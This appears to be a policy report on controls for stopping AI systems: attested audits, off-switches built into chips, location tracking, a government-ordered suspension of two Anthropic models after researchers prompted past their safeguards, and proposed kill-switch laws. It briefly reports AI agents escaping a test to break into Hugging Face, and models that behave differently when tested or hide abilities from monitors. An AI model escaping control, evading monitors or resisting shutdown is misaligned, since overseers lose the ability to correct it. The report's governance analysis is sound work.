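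A value stored with each of Apple's single-use tokens makes it possible to tell which requests came from the same long-lived token. Dittmar and colleagues classify this as a vulnerability, though only the server handling the request should receive all the parts needed. Anyone investigating misuse would want this ability. Apple includes the long-lived token in each encrypted request so that it can act against abuse in future, although it says it doesn't yet use the token this way. With it, Apple could block a device without learning who owns it. Apple may have more need to do this as it relies more on agents that can act across a user's apps.

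### Attested audits

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using the same hardware to check how a model behaves. The developer loads its model into a protected environment, and an auditor loads the test questions and the program that marks the answers. The developer cannot see the questions, so it can't train the model to pass, and the auditor cannot copy the weights. The environment runs the test, signs the result together with the hashes of everything involved, and publishes it in a public registry. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that passed. The researchers built a prototype and ran typical safety tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weights model from Meta.

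Attested audits connect evidence about behaviour to a particular set of weights. Outside evaluators currently have few ways to prove that the model they tested is the one customers get. With attested audits, a hospital could require its triage model to pass a test on several hundred confidential patient cases before use. The hospital's software would then send patient data only to a model shown to have passed. If the vendor replaced the model overnight, the triage rankings would stop until the new version had passed.

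The method inherits the weaknesses of the hardware and the test. Signing a score doesn't make a poor benchmark more informative, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test could still pass. Attestation also can't cover questions the auditor didn't think to ask. Open-ended probing, in which an expert follows up whatever looks odd, is hard to write into a program, so attested audits would probably supplement evaluators like METR rather than replace them.

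*Attestable Audits* covers tests of the model, not how people use it, but a vendor could extend the idea to misuse. It would publish the code of a misuse classifier, run it inside the protected servers and release only agreed totals. Apple's servers already release only records of types specified in advance, so a count of flagged requests would fit the design. The count might show that a hundred people had asked about nerve agents, but someone would have to read the requests to find out whether they were planning an attack or studying chemistry. If the system allowed this, users could check the published code to see when it was possible and who held the key.

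## Off-switches built into AI chips

An iPhone withholds its data from an Apple server that cannot prove which software it is running, but the server keeps working. A stricter control would make a chip stop computing unless someone had recently approved its use. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building such a control into AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. Few guarantees could be more architectural, because the control would be part of the circuits that do the computing.

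Petrie is mainly concerned with chips that thieves or smugglers have taken to unknown locations. An "off" signal may never reach a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. His design is therefore a dead man's switch, which lets the chip run only while approvals keep arriving.

### One authorisation cycle

Petrie calls the checking circuit a security block. Each block carries out a small operation that the chip cannot do without, such as sending packets of data left or right according to their address. It gets permission to do this in four steps:

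1. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit.
4. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.

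Each operation then uses one unit of the allowance, and the block stops working when none are left. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because each request contains a new number. The chip stores only the public key, so the authoriser's secret key can't be stolen from it.

In a hypothetical example, a block performs a billion operations a second, or 86.4 trillion a day, and each licence permits another 100 trillion. The owner requests a new licence every morning. On Wednesday the authoriser refuses, perhaps because an inspector could not find the chip at its registered address.

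| Time | Event | Allowance left (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The chip powers on | 0 |
| Monday, 9:01 | The block accepts a licence | 100 |
| Tuesday, 9:01 | The block has run for a day | 13.6 |
| Tuesday, 9:01 | The block accepts a second licence | 113.6 |
| Wednesday, 9:01 | The authoriser refuses a third | 27.2 |
| Wednesday, 16:34 | The block stops | 0 |

The chip's other blocks run out at around the same time, and its calculations fail. The owner could delay this by running the chip more slowly, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. At half speed from Wednesday morning, the block would last until just after midnight. Unused allowance also builds up. After fifty mornings like Tuesday's, the owner would have nearly eight days in reserve, so the authoriser would have to keep each top-up close to what the chip uses.

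Moving a chip is harder because the allowance resets to zero whenever the power goes off, so a chip unplugged and shipped abroad would arrive locked.

A small allowance makes the stop faster but gives an honest owner less time to repair a broken connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even a courier carrying a storage device as a last resort. A switch that takes days to act could end a long training run or disable stolen chips, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that is paying the wrong supplier this afternoon. Long licences also wouldn't help a data centre that lost its electricity and its network in the same storm. When the power came back, every chip would need a new licence but couldn't get one in the ordinary way.

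### Why the chip needs thousands of blocks

An attacker who disabled a chip's only checking circuit could use the chip freely. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of checking circuits among the circuits that do the computing, so that an attacker would have to disable most of the checking circuits without damaging the logic beside them. This largely reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

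The known physical attacks become much more laborious. A focused ion beam can edit a circuit, but most such tools are too coarse for the features on the most advanced chips, and the attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip. A sudden change in voltage can make a circuit skip a security check, but this is unreliable even against one circuit. Petrie aims to prevent a well-funded secret project, with a billion dollars for example, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. He treats a government attacking its own chips as a harder case.

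He would also mix several kinds of block, so that a mathematical breakthrough or a quantum computer would not unlock all of them. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence must contain 50 that the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, half the secret could have leaked, but someone who had recorded every licence would still need about a year to guess the 50 bits for a new one if the block allowed one guess per second.

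Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks this transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against tampering, judging by the overhead of such protection in smartcards and payment terminals. But even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5% of an H100. The doubt is therefore more about overhead than about whether the design could work. A better reason for caution is that nobody has built one of these chips, so the design hasn't been tested against attack.

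### Working tools and paper designs

Ansari rates how close 20 hardware controls are to use. Policy papers often discuss such controls as if they were already available. Nine of the 20 appear below, five in the two upper tiers and four in the lower ones.

| Ansari's rating | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Export controls; on-site inspections; cloud companies closing accounts | Smugglers send chips through third countries, inspectors cannot watch continuously, and customers can move abroad |
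| Near-term | Locating a chip by signal delay; a registry of advanced chips | Somebody might build equipment to fake locations on a large scale |
| Requires research and development | Embedded off-switches; tamper-resistant counters of how much computing a chip has done | No working prototypes, and the owner can attack the hardware |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several parties have signed; chips that can exchange data quickly only within a fixed group | Nobody has built either |

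The near-term tier covers technology at roughly the laboratory or prototype stage, which needs engineering but no basic research. The most important example is locating a chip by signal delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but can't make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers could be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

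Some parts of an off-switch already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip has a secure start-up process, attestation, and counters that record its operations. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. The security features protect cloud customers from each other and were not designed to withstand an owner who attacks the chip with laboratory equipment.

Ansari's main finding is that the measures an international treaty would need most are the least developed. One estimate cited in the paper is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari also thinks perfect security is the wrong standard. A government could eventually defeat the protections on a few chips, but defeating them on thousands would be very expensive. It may be enough for a treaty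 if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

### The Chip Security Act and location rules

US lawmakers have so far focused on locating chips rather than switching them off. The Chip Security Act, which its sponsors introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

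*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether anyone has diverted the chips, and it could be software, hardware or periodic visits by auditors. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require any of them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text doesn't require surprise inspections, so a smuggler could prepare for the auditors' visit.

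The committee's version did not require manufacturers to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Even the strictest option it allowed would only show where a chip was. A Commerce official who learned that a thousand chips had reached Shenzhen could not turn them off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out.

The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, with few changes, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill.

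In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, recalls Nvidia's representatives privately telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, and Foster admits that the company put nothing in writing.

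Nvidia's later conduct supports Ansari, whose near-term measure became a product within months. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool puts a program on the customer's servers that reads data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia, and on newer chips it includes attestation (TecnoAndroid (2026), *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). It also uses signal delay to estimate the chips' location (EconoTimes (2026), *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

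Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but it has not announced when the requirement takes effect. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties either. The arrangement is still largely contractual, because the customer has to install the program and leave it running. A smuggler would do neither, although the missing signal might lead to an inspection.

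A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would bring US law much closer to Petrie's idea, though checking a licence at connection is a weaker control than an allowance that keeps running out.

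### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia had foreign sales to protect, but its argument still deserves an answer.

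When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in processors, governments and companies worked together to fix them. A kill switch, by contrast, would be a weakness that manufacturers built in deliberately and users couldn't remove. Nvidia's chips also run in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so an error or an attack could endanger people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Nvidia rejects the comparison with wiping a lost phone remotely, because the phone's owner controls that feature. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

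The thousands of blocks in Petrie's design protect the switch from the chip's owner, but they all depend on the same authoriser, so the design is more exposed to this objection than the number of blocks suggests. Somebody who stole the signing key could unlock every chip it covers, and nobody could replace the matching public key on chips already in use, because it is part of the circuit. An attacker could also shut chips down without stealing the key. Destroying every copy of it would disable them permanently, as Petrie acknowledges, and keeping the authoriser offline for longer than the allowances last would disable them until the attack ended. An authoriser that ran out of money could cause the same outage.

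Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as proof that built-in access weakens security, and the case offers some support for its position. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government obtain the keys with legal authority. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could trick the chip into encrypting a call without giving the government a usable way in. Few people bought the product, and the government abandoned it. Blaze's attack is narrower evidence than Nvidia suggests, because it defeated the government's access but didn't let strangers listen to calls. It does show that a control can fail at its only purpose after the manufacturer has built it permanently into the hardware.

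The Salt Typhoon intrusions are a closer match for Nvidia's warning. US law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 US authorities disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of these companies and copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The hackers had benefited from access created for the police. An authoriser for AI chips would be a similarly attractive target. Intruders could approve smuggled chips, delay a rival's licences or study a list of who owns which chips.

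### Split keys, open designs and limited functions

Both precedents involved access to private communications, which an off-switch doesn't need. Petrie requires that nobody be able to use the blocks to leak data, alter calculations or stop legitimate use, but no one has yet shown that the blocks meet this requirement. The chip also has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers, which may worry operators of data centres deliberately cut off from the internet.

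To protect the signing key, Petrie would divide control over it among several independent parties, keep backup copies in different places and use different keys for different batches of chips. Clipper's designers had also split each chip's key in two, but both halves went to agencies of the same government. Ansari describes a more serious version, which would need approval from all or most of a group of governments. Requiring more signatures makes an approval harder to forge but easier to block, so splitting the key helps a regulator who fears theft more than an owner who fears losing access.

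Publishing the off-switch's circuit design would answer the charge of secrecy in Nvidia's statement that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. Outsiders could look for flaws before manufacture, whereas Clipper's encryption method was classified. Petrie also proposes that auditors take apart a sample of finished chips to check that nobody altered the design. Ansari describes a related proposal in which a separate processor, in a sealed enclosure and running on openly published designs, supervises the AI chip. Openness makes a fatal flaw less likely, but nobody can correct the silicon if researchers find one after a million chips have shipped.

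A third approach is to limit what the control can do. A control that only reports a chip's location, for example, can't shut down a hospital. In another scheme that Ansari reviews, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its performance. That would stop serious AI training. It might be enough to keep a simple display working, but hardly enough for radar or a car.

Limited functions are probably the best answer to Nvidia's objection, because nobody can steal a power that was never built into the chip. Nvidia itself accepts software that monitors its chips with the customer's knowledge, and it now requires some customers to use one such program. But a regulator who accepts this answer can no longer disable a stolen chip, which was Petrie's reason for proposing the switch.

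### Purpose, old chips and the power to sign

A chip can halt a calculation but cannot determine its purpose. A model that ranks emergency patients and one that helps someone design a pathogen use much the same arithmetic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, at least when nobody was trying to fool them. But knowing that a customer is training a model doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Petrie suggests that future licences could cover only particular weights or approved workloads. Such licences could keep an unapproved model from running, but someone could still use an approved one to compile files on journalists.

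Manufacturers also can't add the switch to chips they have already sold, because it needs thousands of circuits built into the silicon. An earlier version of Petrie's idea relied on firmware and the security hardware that chips already have. Manufacturers could introduce that version sooner, but it would be easier to defeat by physical attack. Until new chips replace the old ones, anyone refused a licence can look for older hardware. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Small groups of old chips will matter more if this method can keep up with the largest models, which is unclear. The off-switch approach also assumes that a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but a country that builds its own can leave the blocks out.

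Petrie explicitly leaves open who would authorise the chips, mentioning national regulators or the members of an international agreement as possibilities. In Perez's terms, Petrie supplies the technical affordance without settling who has authority to interrupt or what evidence would justify it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that supports building an off-switch for AI, still lists as open questions which institution should run it, when it should be pressed, and how to prevent a misaligned AI from using it to shut down other AI systems.

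Whoever signs the licences would have an architectural guarantee of override against every owner, while the owners would have only the signer's promise to keep approving legitimate use. A breaker in a hospital lets the people who depend on a machine stop it, whereas a machine running on these chips could be stopped by a distant signer who withheld approval.

Off-switches would create a serious imbalance between countries, because the United States currently dominates the supply of advanced chips. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic might switch Claude off in wartime. A foreign defence ministry whose chips needed regular signatures from Washington would have much stronger grounds to object. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, works with the consent of its member states and cannot switch off their reactors remotely. Some governments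 might accept a switch that required several of them to agree, but Ansari found no detailed design for one. A corrupt government could also use licences against its critics, and established AI companies might lobby for rules that keep smaller rivals from getting licences.

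## Government orders to shut down a model

In June 2026 the US government had two AI models switched off worldwide by sending the developer a letter. This required no special circuits in the chips.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, ran behind classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic offered the other, Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's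 staff.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do this. Anthropic's other models kept running.

The order succeeded in stopping the models. Anthropic could cut access without any help from users, and a product that it says had reached hundreds of millions of people became unavailable, apparently within hours. By contrast, Anthropic had told a court that it couldn't switch off the Pentagon's copies of Claude, because the Pentagon controls the machines they run on. The government's position in June was weaker than the result suggests, because it claimed the authority to stop the models but only Anthropic had the technical means. The order therefore depended on the company's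 compliance, which Anthropic gave while publicly disagreeing.

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order.

### What the bypass proved

Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the national security concern, and at first the company received only verbal evidence that somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The source turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

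Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. These results deserve some suspicion because Anthropic was testing the case against its own product, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

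The two sides may have agreed on most of the facts and still disagreed about what counts as a failure. Anthropic sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, leaving a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got answers only to requests within that margin. On that account, Fable's safeguards failed if failure means letting through any answer they were supposed to block, but not if it means letting through dangerous help that weaker models can't give.

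The government still had a reasonable case for acting. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model that Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. On 12 June officials could hardly have known whether one narrow bypass would lead to a broader one, and waiting two weeks to find out would have given attackers that time too. The government has said little about its reasoning since. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter of 26 June in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that negotiations had yielded "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

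Anthropic objected that no developer can currently make a model that resists every bypass, and that withdrawing a model over a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer. The company didn't deny that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted that power to rest on a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

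The US government was among the testers who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, but its early access did not prevent the dispute. Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be to justify withdrawing a model.

Anthropic has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a bypass on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would have given the two sides a more definite basis for their argument in June. But high scores would hurt the companies drafting the scale, and someone would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

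### A blunt control and no rule for resuming

Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so the directive barred only foreigners from using the model, even though a bypass of its safeguards works just as well for an American. The order had the effect of a general safety recall only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest. If it could have, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using a model that the government considered unsafe, while a hospital in Toronto lost access.

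The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls, and advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make the next order less disruptive, but they would require collecting passports or similar identification from millions of people. A service built like Apple's, which avoids learning who sends each request, couldn't comply by blocking only some users.

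The suspension had no expiry date and no published test for ending it, so Anthropic had to negotiate. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags ordinary programming work more often. It also promised the government computing power for research and expanded early access to certain future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce. Some of those promises may well be good policy. But a company whose main product is switched off will agree to a lot, and the public can't tell whether the danger required each term or the government simply wanted it.

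Perez sees something worth copying in how access was restored, because each stage depended on evidence or approval. Existing rules on stopping AI barely cover how access should be restored. The executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed on 2 June didn't specify who may halt a deployment and provided no legal basis for the directive.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would give the government a dedicated power to order a model shut down.

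The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

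Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. When writing the detailed rules, Homeland Security would have to consider milder measures too, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

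An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders action proportionate to the incident, which could be anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and records, warns affected users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
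4. The department verifies this through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary also reports to Congress on the incident and on the determination behind the order.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

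The government would therefore be unable to shut down a model itself, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out. It would depend on the company to act, with fines to encourage it. Violating the rules on emergency orders could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The larger fine would ruin a company near the bill's revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day and might prefer to pay, at least for a while. The department can impose fines only after notice and a chance for a hearing, but it can also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could go to court sooner.

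The definition of a covered incident matters most. It includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage, and a model's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor. It also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text lets the government issue an order only after an incident has occurred. Some of the listed incidents are warning signs rather than disasters, so the government could still use the power preventively.

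The bill would probably not have authorised the June directive. Fable 5 had killed nobody and had not resisted a shutdown, and the Amazon researchers' work looks like the kind of testing that the definition excludes. The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stops applying once a model leaves the controlled environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the argument might fail. It would be odd for Congress to leave this unsettled, since the break-in gave the bill its momentum.

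The text also contains no rule for lifting an order. The company can challenge an order as a mistake, but if the order was right when issued and the company then fixes the problem, nothing requires the Secretary to lift it.

### The other bills in Congress

Several proposals get called kill-switch bills, although they give the decision to different people.

| Bill | Main duty | Who could order a stop | Status |
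|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers keep the ability to slow or stop their models | Homeland Security | Introduced in the House on 23 July; under consideration in mid-September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Anyone selling an advanced model in the United States installs a kill switch | The company | Attempt to fast-track it in the Senate failed on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | A federal standards agency writes guidelines for tracking and controlling agents | Nobody new | Announced in early September; sponsors had not formally introduced it by the middle of the month |
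| Frontier Act | Developers undergo audits and assessments | The Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House in July; under consideration in mid-September |

US House of Representatives records list the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917. Lieu wanted it passed by the end of the year, but Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had no consensus on a federal framework for AI. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted that the House would be away from mid-September until after the midterm elections.

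Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies, not the government, to decide when to use the kill switch. He asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the proposal, saying another study could further delay action.

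Requiring companies only to have a shutdown switch would change little for the ones that worry Congress most. Anthropic showed in June that it can cut off its hosted models, and OpenAI has paused its own training more than once. Kennedy's bill would ensure that other vendors could do the same, but it would not give anyone else the power to force a company at fault to stop.

The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with an earlier step. It would create guidelines for how organisations track agents and verify their builders. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, complained that agents are loose on networks and "nobody can see them or verify who built them" (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hugging Face had this problem when it fought off an intruder it couldn't identify, and most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined published no stable identifiers.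 However, Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary, and the developers of the most evasive agents are the least likely to follow them.

As WLRN describes it, the Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt or limit AI work at any developer whose conduct poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could act before an incident, and their authority would more clearly cover training runs. They would also be more likely to make mistakes, because they would be judging harm that hasn't happened.

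### California's second attempt

Two years earlier, California nearly enacted SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

In November 2026 Newsom endorsed stronger measures, set out in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. After the summer's incidents, he had asked a group of experts to explore how companies and the state could make sure that somebody can shut down a dangerous model before it does more harm. The report recommends that companies develop "verified" protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to the Governor of California's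 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it also proposes mandatory baseline standards, independent checks during training and deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The word "verified" could make California's version better than the federal one on an important point. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department must check a shutdown only after a company reports having carried one out. It could investigate earlier, but the bill doesn't require a drill, so a company might discover during an emergency that its shutdown command misses a recently leased data centre. If California required companies to demonstrate a shutdown, they would find such gaps before an emergency.

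These recommendations bind nobody until they become law. A statute would have to specify which official may sign an order, whether the state must try the least restrictive measure that would work, and how soon a court can review the decision. It would also have to address the state's unusual reach. Because Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, a California order could shut down a model for users in Texas and Germany, who have no vote in California. A federal agency might also rely on the model and want it to keep running.

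### Seven binding requirements in forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems. The best known is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A South Korean statute provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. American states have mostly required companies to report, assess or disclose, which helps with inspection but gives nobody the power to halt a running system. None of the forty fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop or what evidence they must preserve. The AI Kill Switch Act would do somewhat better on evidence by requiring companies to keep the weights and records.

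The count understates governments' power to stop AI systems. Agencies and courts ordered about a hundred of the stops in Perez's incident study, mostly without any law designed for stopping AI. Older powers can work when the harm resembles something they already cover, such as an unsafe vehicle. The June directive is an example of officials using a law written for another purpose.

Congress has previously required a means of stopping a machine. In 1893, it made interstate railroads fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed. But railroads had been running for decades by then, so Paul could still argue that Congress should understand AI better first.

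### Copies that no order can reach

A developer that has published its weights cannot obey a shutdown order, because it doesn't control the computers running the copies. SB 1047 accounted for this by limiting "full shutdown" to models and derivatives under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so one that only publishes weights would probably fall outside it. Critics can reasonably worry that the law would then favour open-weight models, which nobody can shut down, by burdening the models that can be.

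Lieu answers in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the immediate problem is "advanced closed-weight models" that are already hacking other companies. This is a fair reply for now, but it will get weaker if open models reach the abilities that made Mythos alarming, because copies will be widespread by then.

A closed model can also leave its developer's control if someone steals the weights or the model copies itself to an outside server. Perez proposes that emergency authority also cover infrastructure, so that a government could order a cloud company to shut down a copy running in its data centre. Such an order would work against a large operation at a cooperative company but do little about a small one in a private building. Off-switches in chips could in theory stop more copies, but nobody has built them.

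Customers' own copies of a model raise a different problem. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a covered company to be able to stop its technology, and it has no exemption for military networks. Read literally, it might require Anthropic to keep a remote switch for the Pentagon's copies of Claude, which the Pentagon has accused the company of having. Homeland Security could probably exclude those copies when it updates the definitions. Otherwise, it would be requiring a control that the Pentagon treats as grounds for banning a supplier.

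### Services that depend on the model

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't require this, since few hospitals earn $500 million from an AI system. But the software would fail if it relied on a model that the government had ordered shut down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses generally.

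The June withdrawal was a fairly mild test, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and customers could go back to older Claude models. Had the order come a year later, thousands of companies might have built their products around it. Even in June, the shutdown may have made some people less safe. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own networks lost it for at least two weeks, and the foreign ones for longer, while attackers with other tools were unaffected. An order that stops a dangerous use of a model also stops its defensive uses, so officials who count only the attacks prevented will shut down too much.

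The bill's graduated measures are a good but partial answer. If agents on one account are attacking a power company, the vendor can suspend that account without cutting off the hospitals. If the fault affects everyone, the vendor might move them to an earlier version. But Homeland Security has to consider these measures, and the risk to critical infrastructure, only when it writes the rules, and it need not require a fallback. An earlier version may also have the same fault, or behave differently enough to break a product tuned to the newer one.

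Deployers have to do much of the preparation for a shutdown order. A hospital that has never practised working without the model will urge the government not to issue one. The more organisations depend on a model without a fallback, the harder it is for any official to shut it down, even with good reason.

### Forged orders and provoked ones

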